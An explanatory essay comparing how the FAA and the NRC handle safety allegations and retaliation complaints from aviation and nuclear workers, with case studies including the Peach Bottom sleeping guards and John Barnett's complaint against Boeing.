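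In the fiscal 2020 airline case, the Office of Audit and Evaluation investigated because an FAA inspector had reported the managers who allowed the flights. If one of the airline's mechanics had reported only that the aircraft did not meet airworthiness limits, the case would normally have gone to Flight Standards, and probably to the same office that had allowed the aircraft to fly. In February 2022, the Office of Audit and Evaluation received four similar disclosures from FAA employees that officials had overlooked serious safety shortcomings at a passenger airline, and it found a violation in each.

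Manufacturing workers could not bypass the division either. In fiscal 2022, the Office of Audit and Evaluation referred ten manufacturing cases, all to Aircraft Certification. In one, a member of a delegated unit reported interference with their responsibilities. By the time of the annual report, Aircraft Certification had found no violation in five cases and a violation in one, and four were still open. Ten cases are too few to show leniency, and the one-line summaries do not give outsiders enough information to judge whether the five were decided correctly.

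The sufficiency review is meant to compensate for the conflict. The Office of Audit and Evaluation has not approved the company's work, and its director reports to the Administrator, not to the head of aviation safety. The office can reject an investigation report that skips an allegation or reaches a conclusion its evidence does not support. In the mechanic's case, a reviewer could notice that an inspector had checked the stamp but never looked at the repair.

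The review is weaker when the dispute is about engineering judgement. If the inspector examined the repair and called it acceptable, the reviewer would need another engineer to tell whether that was right, and the record contains only the evidence that the division chose to collect. The office may open its own investigations, but under the 2014 order it draws investigators from the divisions for those too. The office is therefore independent in reviewing procedure, but its independence on technical questions is much less certain. The FAA disputed parts of the Seattle Times investigation, saying the office was more independent than the newspaper had suggested.

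### Voluntary reporting schemes

Aviation also has schemes for people who report their own mistakes. These are separate from the whistleblower channels and offer leniency in return for information.

NASA runs the best-known reporting program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same error six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

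NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

The Aviation Safety Action Program works inside individual companies, under an agreement between the company, the FAA and usually a union. An employee's report goes to a committee with a member from each. If the committee accepts it, the members agree on corrective action, such as retraining, and normally neither the FAA nor the company punishes the employee. The committee excludes reports involving crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

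Both schemes collect information that a whistleblower channel would rarely receive. A tired pilot who set the wrong altitude and corrected it in time has nobody to accuse and may have broken no rule. But hundreds of similar reports can reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch. The person who made the error can also explain what they were thinking, which an inspector could not learn from the records.

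These voluntary reporting programs are a poor fit for the mechanic with the misused stamp. Their leniency doesn't cover deliberate falsification, and under the Aviation Safety Action Program, the company he was accusing would have had a seat on the committee that reviewed his report. NASA removes identifying details from the reports it receives, which makes people willing to report but also prevents the FAA from using those reports to investigate a particular factory.

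Workers sometimes use the whistleblower channel to allege that they were punished for reporting a problem through another system. In 2021 an airline mechanic told the FAA that he had suffered retaliation after using the Aviation Safety Action Program to report the operation of an unairworthy aircraft. A medical helicopter pilot reported being suspended for raising training problems through the employer's safety management system. The FAA found no violation in the mechanic's case and was still investigating the pilot's when it reported to Congress.

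Companies can also normally avoid an FAA fine by disclosing their own violations and proposing a lasting fix. In January 2022, a records worker at a repair station alleged that they had been fired for reporting a supervisor's drug use and inaccurate maintenance records. The FAA listed the matter as being resolved through the operator's voluntary disclosure program. It is unclear from the annual report whether the repair station made its disclosure before or after the worker contacted the FAA. Companies have less reason to disclose violations early if they can still avoid a fine by doing so after an employee has reported them.

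## Sending an allegation to the accused company without exposing its source

FAA inspectors normally investigate an industry worker's report themselves, while the NRC often sends the accused company a request for information and reviews its written answer. Historically, the NRC made such requests for about 40 percent of the allegations it received, according to its allegation report for 2008.

Under the NRC's January 2024 directive, its offices should ask the licensee for information "whenever possible and appropriate", because the licensee is primarily responsible for safety and can act quickly. If a worker reports a cracked pipe, the plant's engineers can inspect it and start repairs that afternoon, while an NRC specialist may have to travel from a regional office and cannot do the repair. The NRC also hopes to learn from the answer how the licensee treats employees' concerns, and expects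 the licensee to learn something about its own safety culture.

The company may prefer to find nothing wrong, and its inquiry may lead it to the person who complained. Most of the NRC's rules on these requests are meant to limit one of these problems.

### When the NRC should not ask the company

The Allegation Review Board normally decides whether to make a request. It generally should not do so under any of four conditions:

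- The NRC cannot give the company enough detail without revealing who the alleger is, unless the alleger understands the risk and does not object.
- The company could use what it learns to compromise an NRC investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers or the people who would normally receive the request, so an independent and effective evaluation is unlikely.
- The information came from a federal or state agency that does not want the company to have it.

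Even when none of these applies, the board considers the site's history of allegations, how well the company answered earlier requests, and whether an NRC inspection would work better, alone or alongside a request. It also considers the alleger's views. If staff know who the alleger is, they should make all reasonable efforts to tell that person before contacting the company. An alleger's objection carries the most weight when the request could reveal their identity.

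None of the four conditions applies when there is an overriding safety issue, because only the company can shut a valve or stop a reactor. Even then, an alleger with a formal confidentiality agreement normally gets a chance to object, but staff can go ahead if they have considered the objection and still think the request is necessary. Whether to tell the company who the person is remains a separate decision, which the agency's commissioners have to make if the person does not agree or staff cannot reach them.

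### What the company has to answer

The NRC asks the company for a written report on the allegation. The company's reviewers should be qualified and independent, and the company has to describe how it met those expectations. If it interviews workers, it should supply the questions and explain how it chose the number of interviewees. It should also justify the size of any sample of documents or equipment and identify any possible violation of NRC requirements that it finds. The NRC asks the company to call and discuss its plans so that both sides understand the allegation the same way. The NRC keeps its request letter off the public docket and limits who may see it inside the company.

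The demand about samples matters because a company can give a truthful answer that proves very little. Suppose a worker alleges that a contractor made bad welds throughout a cooling system that has 400 welds. The company examines five and finds them all sound. If it chose the five that were easiest to reach, the NRC has learned almost nothing about the other 395.

NRC staff have to judge whether the company's answer is adequate, and should verify some of it by another method. They may confirm that a procedure the company cites exists and applies, read recent inspection results in the same area, ask follow-up questions, or carry out their own inspection. Some of these methods are much stronger than others. Confirming that a procedure exists and applies doesn't show whether anyone follows it, yet the directive accepts that check as verification. If the company's review was not thorough, staff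 can ask the company to do more, or they can take over the work themselves.

### How far the NRC protects a name

The NRC promises allegers "all reasonable efforts" to protect their identity, but tells them that this protection has limits. Staff may share an alleger's name only with colleagues who need it for their work, and where practical they remove it from documents before the documents leave the allegation file. The Office of Investigations always learns the name if the allegation involves wrongdoing or discrimination.

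The NRC neither confirms nor denies to the company or the public that someone is an alleger. It has to give the same reply about everyone, because if it denied the wrong guesses and stayed silent about the right one, a manager could identify the alleger by asking about each employee in turn.

This policy cannot stop a manager from working out who made an allegation from its details. Suppose the NRC asks a plant about a worn bearing that someone put back in an emergency generator on the night of June 4. If only two technicians worked that night, and one had argued with the supervisor about the bearing, the supervisor can guess who reported it. The NRC could protect the technician better by asking about bearing maintenance over the past year, but the company might then examine the wrong bearings and honestly report that it found no problem.

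Some circumstances can also force the NRC to disclose a name outside the agency:

- an overriding safety issue makes it necessary;
- a court or one of the NRC's own adjudicators orders it;
- Congress or another government agency needs it;
- the NRC needs it for an enforcement hearing or a wrongdoing investigation;
- the Freedom of Information Act requires it;
- the alleger has acted in a way that defeats the purpose of the protection.

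In discrimination cases the NRC always tells the employer who complained. In other cases, staff generally need approval from the head of their office to release an alleger's name without the alleger's agreement, although investigators pursuing wrongdoing can decide for themselves. If the NRC gives the company a name, it normally does so in conversation and leaves it out of the letter.

For people who will not talk on these terms, the NRC can offer confidential-source status, which gives stronger protection under a written agreement. It does not offer this routinely, since most allegers accept the standard terms, and it never offers it for discrimination concerns. Staff can grant the status by telephone, usually with a signed agreement to follow within two weeks. When they meet a confidential source, they may use a rental car instead of a government vehicle, and they may send letters in plain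 envelopes without a government return address.

Even a confidential source has no absolute guarantee of anonymity. A court can order the NRC to reveal the name, though the agency will then try to limit who sees it. The commissioners can also require disclosure in an NRC proceeding, after considering whether the same information is available elsewhere and where the source now works. In extreme cases the NRC can revoke confidentiality, for example if the source deliberately gave it false information. The main practical benefit of a confidentiality agreement is that more senior officials have to approve most disclosures. Someone who refuses such an agreement may receive a subpoena, if the NRC knows how to reach them.

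### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In 2007, Exelon owned the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a contractor called Wackenhut supplied its guards. That March, a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC's inspectors at the plant on behalf of guards who were afraid to complain themselves. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed what happened to the letter.

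The manager wrote that guards worn out by overtime and 12-hour shifts were taking naps of 10 to 15 minutes or longer. He said they woke for radio checks, or had colleagues wake them, and then went back to sleep. He also said that guards feared retaliation, and that both Exelon and the NRC knew about the sleeping but did not really want to catch anyone. He recommended covert checks, including cameras in the guard towers and in the staging area, where guards waited between duties. He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut that the letter existed.

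The regional review board met on March 29 and April 11 and saw no immediate safety issue. The NRC had looked into three allegations about the guard force in 2005 and substantiated none. An engineer who read the new letter also thought it contradicted itself, because it said that guards had seen colleagues asleep in the towers but also that the sleepers lay out of sight. He later conceded that the earlier cases may have made him less sensitive to this one. Nobody asked the former manager to clear up the contradiction. He told the Office of the Inspector General that if the NRC had called, he could have named guards who would confirm the sleeping.

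The Office of Investigations did not open a case either, because the letter gave no names, dates or other specifics about misconduct by managers, according to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008). The NRC had decided not to ask for these details. It honored the manager's request because it did not want to discourage him and others from reporting again.

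On April 30 the region sent Exelon the allegations that guards slept in the towers "and other areas", that they feared retaliation, and that managers knew about the sleeping but did too little. It did not mention the staging area or explain how guards woke each other for radio checks. The NRC review team presumed that staff had left out the guards' methods to protect the manager and the people who had talked to him. The same day, four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at the plant, but the region had not asked them to look for sleeping guards.

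Exelon gave the job to two corporate investigators who did not report to the plant's management. They checked working hours and internal complaints, and interviewed five managers and nine guards. They concentrated on the towers because the NRC had mentioned them, and never visited the staging area, or "ready room". On May 30 Exelon reported that it had not substantiated any of the concerns. It cited its radio checks, its supervisors' visits, and a rule that guards stand up and walk around about every 15 minutes.

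The NRC inspector who reviewed this answer doubted that supervisors could surprise anyone in a tower. He phoned the plant about the radio checks and was satisfied with the explanation. Exelon had also cited "random observations" of the towers, but nobody at the NRC asked how it made them or which guards it had interviewed. The inspector told the Office of the Inspector General that the agency lacked the resources to routinely verify companies' answers. A branch chief said he did not question a licensee's integrity without a reason. The region closed the allegation as unsubstantiated on August 22.

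Nineteen days later, a reporter from the New York television station WCBS told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. The region convened a board that day, treated the matter as potentially significant, and informed Exelon. The video came from a guard, Kerry Beal, who had first told his supervisor about the sleeping in February, according to his lawyers' account in *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations and Its Campaign*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO, a watchdog group, had also received the former manager's letter.

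Beal had filmed on four occasions between March and August. NRC inspectors confirmed that the video showed ten inattentive guards, all from the same team. Exelon's investigators had interviewed nobody from that team in May, because it was off duty. The guards were in the ready room, where they had to be ready to respond to an attack but were not guarding a post. The door was locked, and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside. The NRC concluded that their inattention had weakened parts of the plant's defenses but had not significantly degraded its overall security. In January 2009 it proposed fining Exelon $65,000, after NRC investigators found that guards had been deliberately inattentive and had deliberately failed to report one another.

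POGO investigator Peter Stockton claimed in *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar* that Exelon turned down a $150,000 upgrade of the ready room in 2006. Wackenhut had requested the upgrade to help guards stay alert. If Stockton was right, Exelon had a warning about that room well before the NRC sent it to look at the towers.

The case also showed how easily an internal inquiry can find a source. When Exelon questioned guards in September, several identified the colleague they believed had made the video. He ended his own interview and said he would answer questions only with the NRC present. Exelon soon replaced Wackenhut with its own security force and rehired other guards but not Beal, according to TMIA's *'Sleeping Guards' in the local news*, a timeline on a campaign group's website. His lawyers accused both Exelon and the NRC of retaliation.

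### What the NRC concluded and changed

NRC officials disagreed about whether the region should have taken the allegation to Exelon. Lisamarie Jarriel, the agency's allegation adviser, concluded in a memo attached to the 2008 review that the request had followed the rules. One of her reasons was that the sleeping was an overriding safety issue that needed the company's prompt attention. This is hard to reconcile with the board's view that there was no immediate safety issue, or with the month the region took to write to Exelon. She also argued that the letter had gone to senior managers far removed from the guards. Her one criticism was that she could find no basis for the staff accepting Exelon's answer about how managers had dealt with earlier sleeping.

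The Office of the Inspector General reached the opposite conclusion about the request. Guards feared retaliation from Exelon's managers, who had allegedly failed to deal with the sleeping. The office therefore considered both concerns allegations against management that the region should have kept from the company. It also faulted the region for disregarding the former manager's wish that Exelon not learn of his letter, and for failing to use the security inspection.

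The NRC review team doubted, with some reason, that more questions would have exposed the sleeping any sooner. Guards on the team denied knowing about it even to the NRC's special inspectors in September, and resident inspectors who made extra checks at odd hours caught nobody. The manager had suggested covert methods, such as having NRC staff join the guard force, but the review team worried that secret surveillance could startle armed guards. A telephone call to the manager would not have carried that risk. He knew guards who were willing to talk, and Beal was already collecting the evidence.

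The NRC issued interim guidance in response, and its current directive keeps the main changes. Staff should now normally try to contact an alleger who has left contact details but asked for no further contact. They explain why staying involved would help and ask whether the person objects to the NRC sending a request to the company. If the person still wants no contact, the NRC respects that unless it needs more information to protect the public. The NRC also responded to Peach Bottom by requiring companies to justify their interviews, staff to verify part of the company's answer, and managers to brief inspectors on open allegations.

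A letter written under these rules would have required Exelon to explain why it had spoken to only nine guards. But the letter might still have left out the ready room, because the NRC continues to withhold details that could identify an alleger. At Peach Bottom, Exelon needed some of those details to know where to look.

### The dispute over how often to ask

Under the directive in force during the Peach Bottom case, NRC staff were to refer "as many allegations as possible" to licensees. In a 2009 letter to the NRC, POGO demanded that the agency change this to "as few allegations as possible". The group accepted that the company must hear about an immediate hazard and that its proposal would require more NRC staff and money.

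POGO's main argument was that people go to the NRC because they want the NRC to act. Many have already complained to the company or are too afraid to. POGO also saw a conflict of interest in a company investigating its own management's failures, and said it knew of recent cases in which companies had suppressed the results. The NRC can compel testimony and documents, which a company's investigators cannot do. POGO also argued that guards widely believed the NRC was on the industry's side, and that the agency could largely avoid exposing allegers if it did most of the investigating itself.

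The NRC kept its policy. In slides for a public meeting that February, shortly before POGO sent its letter, the NRC (2009) had affirmed the use of requests and promised more formal decisions about when to make them. In *Comments on Revised Allegations Guidance*, POGO investigator Drake (2010) acknowledged that the agency had adopted several of POGO's other recommendations, but complained that staff had not addressed the argument that allegers want the NRC itself to act.

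The NRC's official wording has since moved away from the position that POGO attacked and then back toward it. The policy statement in the NRC's November 2010 directive referred to requesting information about "selected allegations, if appropriate". The 2024 policy is to ask "whenever possible and appropriate", though the company now has to explain much more about how it reached its answer.

Each side's argument is stronger for a different kind of allegation. A company is well placed to examine a pump or recheck a calculation, and an NRC engineer can inspect the same pump afterwards. The company's knowledge of the site helps much less when the evidence is what frightened employees will admit, as it was at Peach Bottom. Guards who think their managers will punish them have little reason to confide in investigators who work for the same company.

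POGO's claim about exposure is less certain. An NRC inspector who asks about the generator bearing from June 4 gives the supervisor the same clue as a letter requesting information would. But the inspector can hide that interest among other questions, while the letter states that someone has made an allegation. At its 2009 meeting, the NRC asked participants which method is more likely to identify an alleger.

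### What the FAA tells companies

Like the NRC, the FAA tries to keep a worker's name from the company. Inspectors often need the company's records, staff and explanation of events to investigate a complaint. The NRC has written rules on when to withhold an allegation, when to consult the alleger first, and how to test the company's answer. The FAA's practice is less well documented, so it is harder to establish what its inspectors may tell the company about the substance of a complaint, what they should do in the situations the NRC's rules cover, or whether a worker could object before they shared the details.

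Small teams pose the same problem in both industries. Even if the FAA had carefully guarded the name of the mechanic who reported the misuse of his personal stamp, the company could easily have identified him once an inspector asked to see the work signed off with that stamp.

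## Retaliation complaints and the Labor Department's share of the work

When an airline fires a mechanic for reporting a skipped inspection, the FAA investigates the inspection and OSHA, part of the Labor Department, investigates the firing. Nuclear workers also take retaliation complaints to OSHA, but the NRC can also investigate the retaliation and can penalize the company without waiting for the Labor Department.

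### How aviation divides a case

A retaliation case under AIR21 starts at the Labor Department. The statute requires the department to notify the employer and the FAA Administrator in writing of the allegations and the substance of the supporting evidence. OSHA and the FAA then investigate separately, though the FAA told Congress that they coordinate closely.

The law does not require the FAA to notify the Labor Department when a worker reports retaliation. A worker who tells only the FAA about being fired has not filed a retaliation complaint, which must go to the Labor Department. A worker misled by the FAA's description of its AIR21 program might report only to the FAA, wait months for a reply, and miss the deadline for seeking reinstatement.

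OSHA and the FAA can reach their conclusions independently. AIR21 protects reports of alleged violations as well as proven ones, so OSHA can find that an airline retaliated even if the FAA finds nothing wrong with the aircraft. The FAA can also confirm a violation while OSHA concludes that the worker lost the job for another reason. In November 2019, a mechanic told the FAA that an airline had retaliated after the mechanic documented missing fire seals in a cargo bin. The FAA found a violation of its rules and recorded the corrective or enforcement action as complete, but that result does not establish whether the airline retaliated against the mechanic.

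A safety finding can still help a worker's retaliation case. The law firm Hodgson Russ described a medical transport pilot who believed that the schedule gave pilots too little rest. He asked the FAA for an opinion, turned down two flights while he waited, and lost his job. Two months after he filed an AIR21 complaint, the FAA substantiated his allegations and said it would take enforcement action. OSHA found that he had engaged in protected activity. The FAA's conclusion made it hard to dismiss his concern as an excuse for refusing work, but OSHA still had to examine why he had lost his job.

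The agencies' powers differ too. If an airline fires a mechanic for complaining about an aircraft, OSHA can order the airline to take the mechanic back, but grounding the aircraft is up to the FAA, which cannot order reinstatement.

### An AIR21 case from filing to appeal

Suppose an airline fires a mechanic on May 1, 2026, three weeks after she reported that a supervisor had signed off on landing gear inspections that nobody did. The airline says it fired her for arriving late.

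She has 90 days to file, until July 30, and someone else may file for her. The law clearly covers her employer. Since December 2020 it has also covered aircraft manufacturers directly, and OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* lists contractors, subcontractors and suppliers as well. She would lose the law's protection if she had deliberately caused the violation without instructions from the airline.

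OSHA first checks whether her complaint contains enough to investigate. She must make an initial showing that her report was a "contributing factor" in the firing, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if there were other reasons. If she cannot, OSHA must dismiss the complaint. The airline fired her soon after the report, which helps her make that showing.

The same test applies when OSHA decides the case, and it helps workers because employers rarely have only one reason for firing someone. The mechanic does not have to prove that the airline invented her lateness, or that her report mattered more than the lateness did. She can win even if she was late six times, as long as the report helped turn a warning into a dismissal.

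The airline can then defend itself by proving that it would have fired her anyway. It needs "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the "more likely than not" of most civil cases and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A manager's statement that lateness is serious would probably not be enough. Records of the airline firing other mechanics who were late just as often but had reported nothing would be much stronger. If the airline produces such proof at the start, OSHA does not investigate.

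OSHA has 60 days from receiving the complaint to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe it. The airline can reply in writing and present statements from witnesses. If OSHA sides with the mechanic, it issues a preliminary order requiring the airline to reinstate her with back pay and compensate her for other losses. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing. An objection suspends every part of the order except reinstatement, according to the Federal Register notice of the AIR21 procedures, so the mechanic could be earning wages again while the airline contests the case. If neither side requests a hearing, the order becomes final and no court can review it.

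Early reinstatement is one of AIR21's main benefits, but an airline may be able to resist it. The law lets the Labor Department or the worker go to federal court when an employer ignores a final order, but those provisions do not mention preliminary orders. Whistleblower Network News, in *Advocates call for action on loophole in airline safety whistleblower law*, reported complaints about a loophole in enforcement and about delays caused by understaffing and a lack of resources.

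At the hearing, an administrative law judge in the Labor Department considers the case afresh. There is no right to a jury (National Law Review). Under OSHA's (2003) procedures, the losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, which is unrelated to the NRC's Allegation Review Board despite the shared initials. After that, either side has 60 days to take the final order to a federal court of appeals.

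The Labor Department is supposed to issue its final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing. But the law sets no deadline for starting the hearing, and requires only that hearings proceed "expeditiously". A case can therefore wait for years between OSHA's decision and the judge's.

If the mechanic wins, she can recover her job, back pay, compensation and reasonable legal costs. If she loses, she risks little beyond her own costs, because the department can award the employer no more than $1,000 in legal fees, even for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint. The two sides can settle at any time before the final order if the department agrees.

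### John Barnett's case against Boeing

John Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina plant where Boeing assembles the 787. He raised concerns with managers and the FAA about loose metal shavings, faulty oxygen masks and undocumented defects, according to WeMoral's *John Barnett*. In 2017 the FAA confirmed part of his account. It found that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 parts that did not meet requirements, and told the company to take corrective action.

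The FAA's finding did not settle whether Boeing had punished Barnett. By his own account, he was pushed into early retirement in 2017. He filed an AIR21 complaint in January of that year, and OSHA closed it in Boeing's favor in 2020, after an investigation that lasted at least three years, though the law allows 60 days.

OSHA's reason for the dismissal is not entirely clear. In March 2024 its chief of staff, Emily Hargrove, relayed a colleague's explanation that "there wasn't evidence that there was a violation of the underlying laws". Her email appears in SkyGoFly's *Boeing faces 32 whistleblower complaints in three years documents show*, a post on an aviation forum. If "underlying laws" meant aviation safety rules, the explanation is hard to reconcile with the FAA's findings and with a statute that protects reports of alleged violations. But the phrase could also mean AIR21, in which case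 OSHA had found no illegal retaliation. Hargrove also asked whether OSHA had referred any safety issues from the complaint to the FAA, which suggests that the link between the agencies was hard to follow even for a senior official inside OSHA.

Barnett took the case to a Labor Department judge. His *First Amended Complaint* described it as an action for wrongful retaliation. Seven years after he first filed, the two sides were still exchanging documents and questioning witnesses, and he had not had a hearing, according to Whistleblower Network News.

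Barnett died on March 9, 2024, in Charleston, where he had been giving evidence in the case. The county coroner and the Charleston police concluded that he died by suicide. OSHA then reviewed its handling of his complaint, as Al Jazeera reported in *Boeing hit with 32 whistleblower claims, as dead worker's case reviewed*. His family sued Boeing for wrongful death a year later and settled in 2025. The terms were confidential, but WeMoral reported that court papers later showed a figure of $50,000. The settlement did not establish whether Boeing had retaliated against him, and no judge ruled on the question before he died.

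The division of work helped in Barnett's case because the FAA could act on the missing parts in 2017 without waiting for anyone to decide why he had left Boeing. If one agency had been required to settle both matters, Boeing might have had a reason to delay the safety inquiry as well. But being right about the parts did little to speed up Barnett's retaliation complaint.

### Section 211 beside AIR21

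Nuclear workers bring similar complaints under section 211, titled *Employee protection* in the U.S. Code. Workers must meet the same test as in aviation, and employers bear the same burden. The two processes differ mostly in timing and access to the courts.

| | AIR21 | Section 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for filing | 90 days after the retaliation | 180 days after the retaliation |
| Whom the Labor Department notifies | Employer and FAA | Employer, NRC and Energy Department |
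| Time limit for the investigation | 60 days | 30 days |
| What the worker must show | Protected activity was a contributing factor | Same |
| What the employer must prove to escape liability | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway | Same |
| Earliest reinstatement order | After OSHA's investigation | After a hearing and a recommended decision for the worker |
| Time limit for the department's final order | 120 days after the hearing ends | 90 days after the complaint arrives |
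| New case in a federal trial court | No provision | Yes, if there is no final decision within one year and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith |
| Appeal from the final order | Federal court of appeals, within 60 days | Same |

Nuclear workers once had even less time to file a retaliation complaint than aviation workers do now. The limit was 30 days until Congress raised it to 180 in 1992, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act*. The longer deadline matters because people may spend the first weeks after a firing looking for work, using the company's own appeal process or trying to find a lawyer.

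The right to go to federal court after a year dates from 2005. The court considers the case from the beginning rather than just reviewing the Labor Department's work so far. OSHA's *District court jurisdiction of retaliation complaints under the Energy Reorganization Act* requires the worker to give 15 days' notice. If Barnett had worked at a nuclear plant and filed on the same date, he could have gone to a federal judge in January 2018, about two years before OSHA closed his case. A lawsuit has its own delays and costs, but the option gives a worker a way out of a stalled case and gives the department a reason to finish on time.

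AIR21 is better than the nuclear law for a worker who wins quickly at OSHA. An airline mechanic could get a reinstatement order about two months after filing, while a nuclear technician would first need to win at a hearing. But early reinstatement doesn't help someone whose complaint OSHA dismisses or leaves undecided, and both happened to Barnett.

Some aviation workers sue under state law instead. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, July 2026) describes a case that Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk Aero, filed in a California court. O'Neill alleges that Wisk cut FAA-required software testing to meet a flight deadline, then fired her weeks after her second internal report.

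Section 211 also separates the hazard from the employment dispute more explicitly than AIR21 does. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a worker has filed a related retaliation complaint. It also may not consider a Labor Department finding of no illegal retaliation when judging whether the hazard exists. Without this rule, an employer that won the retaliation case could argue that the worker's safety claims were unreliable too. But a technician might lose because the plant had good reasons to fire him and still be right about a cracked pipe.

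### Why the NRC can punish retaliation itself

For reactors, the NRC's own rule against retaliation is 10 CFR 50.7, which forbids licensees, licence applicants and their contractors from punishing workers for protected activity. An employer that retaliates violates an NRC requirement, just as it would by skipping a required valve test, so the Office of Investigations can investigate and the NRC can impose a fine or take action against the licence.

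The NRC and the Labor Department can examine the same firing at the same time, for different purposes. A technician who wants his job back has to file with the Labor Department within 180 days, and telling the NRC does not pause that deadline. If the Labor Department or a court finds illegal retaliation first, the NRC can send the company a letter asking how it views the finding and what it is doing to reassure other workers. The NRC sent no such letters in 2024.

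The FAA had much less power over retaliation until May 2024, when *Public Law 118–63* (2024) authorized it to impose fines under AIR21. The maximum for a company other than a small business is $75,000 per violation. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation, according to the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, and the FAA can impose up to $1.2 million without going to court.

The FAA still depends on the Labor Department. According to a summary of the law by the House Transportation Committee Democrats, the FAA can fine an airline or manufacturer for retaliation only after an adjudication has found that it occurred. When an employer ignores a final order, the two agencies must consult on whether to sue the company, fine it, or do both. If an AIR21 case takes seven years, the FAA has to wait to impose its fine. The NRC, by contrast, can begin its own investigation as soon as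 a worker provides enough facts.

### Mediation before an investigation

A nuclear worker who complains to the NRC about retaliation has to provide facts suggesting that the worker engaged in protected activity, that the employer took action against the worker, that the people responsible knew about the protected activity, and that the activity was at least part of their reason for acting. The NRC calls this a *prima facie* showing. The facts have to be enough to justify looking further, but they don't have to prove retaliation.

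The NRC then offers the worker a choice between an investigation and mediation with the employer. In the mediation program, known as Early Alternative Dispute Resolution, a neutral mediator helps the two sides look for a settlement. Both have to agree to take part, and either can leave at any time. The worker can still ask for an investigation if the talks fail. If the two sides settle, the NRC does not investigate the alleged retaliation or penalize the company for it. The agency treats settlements from a company's own mediation program the same way.

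NRC lawyers check the settlements, including those the Labor Department passes on, for terms that restrict a worker in ways the NRC's rules forbid. An employer cannot, for example, pay a technician to keep quiet about a faulty pump as part of a settlement over his dismissal.

In 2024, 41 percent of the discrimination concerns from reactor sites met the four-part test, up from 39 percent in 2023. By April 30, 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the concerns raised in 2024, but most of the cases that warranted investigation were still open, so this is weak evidence of leniency.

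The NRC had closed 26 percent of the cases that met the test. In 83 percent of those closed cases, or about 22 percent of all cases that met the test, the worker was offered mediation or an investigation but withdrew the complaint before the agency reached a conclusion. The numbers may be very small, since the percentages would fit five withdrawals among six closed cases, out of 23 that met the test.

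Settlements through the NRC's program probably explain few of these withdrawals. The agency offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and eight of those offers led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025, only one of the mediated cases had settled, and it came from an allegation made before 2024. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled. Workers may also have withdrawn because they settled privately, found another job, preferred to concentrate on their Labor Department case, or no longer thought complaining was worth the strain. The NRC's report does not give their reasons, so we cannot tell from the 83 percent figure whether workers left satisfied or discouraged.

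The NRC argues that settling a dispute early through mediation limits the damage to the workplace, and does so faster than an investigation. Mediation can also be better for the worker. An NRC investigation might take a year and end in a fine, none of which goes to the person who lost the job. A settlement can provide money, a reference or a return to work soon enough to help.

However, the public and other workers lose something when a case settles, because nobody establishes whether a manager retaliated and the company avoids a penalty that might have deterred others. An employer with enough money could settle every strong case and never have a finding against it. Workers with the strongest evidence may also get the best offers, which would leave the NRC to investigate the weaker cases and substantiate few of them. Investigations of alleged retaliation rose in fiscal 2025 but remained well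 below their pre-pandemic level, according to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*. It is unclear how much mediation contributed to the lower number.

When mediation succeeds, it resolves the worker's dispute but leaves less evidence about how the employer behaved. A settlement ends the inquiry into the retaliation, but the NRC still works on the safety concern that the worker originally raised and still counts the allegation in its statistics. However, most of the plants listed in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which covers January 2022 to June 2026, had only one or two cases a year that met the test. If the only such case at a plant settles, the NRC may have no finding about retaliation there.

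The NRC can partly make up for this by interviewing other workers. It closed all the discrimination concerns raised in 2024 at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida without substantiating any, and a third of the workers who raised them decided not to pursue them. But after interviewing about 75 people in the plant's operations organization, an NRC team concluded that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers.

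## Using allegations to find workplaces where people fear to speak

As the Saint Lucie plant showed, allegations can point to a problem in a workplace even when the individual complaints fail. The NRC therefore tracks how many each site produces, who sends them and what they are about.

The NRC uses "chilling effect" for the perception that an employer is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. This perception may follow a single event or decision. If it spreads beyond isolated individuals, for example to a whole shift or department, the NRC calls the result a chilled work environment.

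### Whose allegations count

When the NRC uses allegations to judge a workplace, it counts those from the licensee's current and former employees and contract workers, and from anonymous sources. Most of these people could have gone to the company, so an allegation to the regulator may mean that they were afraid to, or that they did so without result. The NRC assumes that anonymous allegations come from people who work on site, although it can't check this.

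The count leaves out allegations from members of the public, who can say little about what it is like to work at the plant. It also leaves out wrongdoing that NRC staff themselves suspect or that company managers report in their official capacity. Managers' reports made up 48 percent of all wrongdoing concerns in 2024, and counting them would make a company look worse for being open with its regulator.

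Large sites produce more allegations because more people work there, so the NRC adjusts for size. In 2024 the median operating site had three allegations from onsite sources. A site with one reactor qualified for a closer look if it had more than 2.25 times the median (at least seven allegations), a site with two if it had more than 3 times (at least ten), and a site with three if it had more than 4.5 times (at least fourteen). The NRC can also group sites by headcount, and it accounts for temporary increases in the workforce. Only Saint Lucie in Florida and Quad Cities in Illinois, which have two reactors each, passed the threshold that year.

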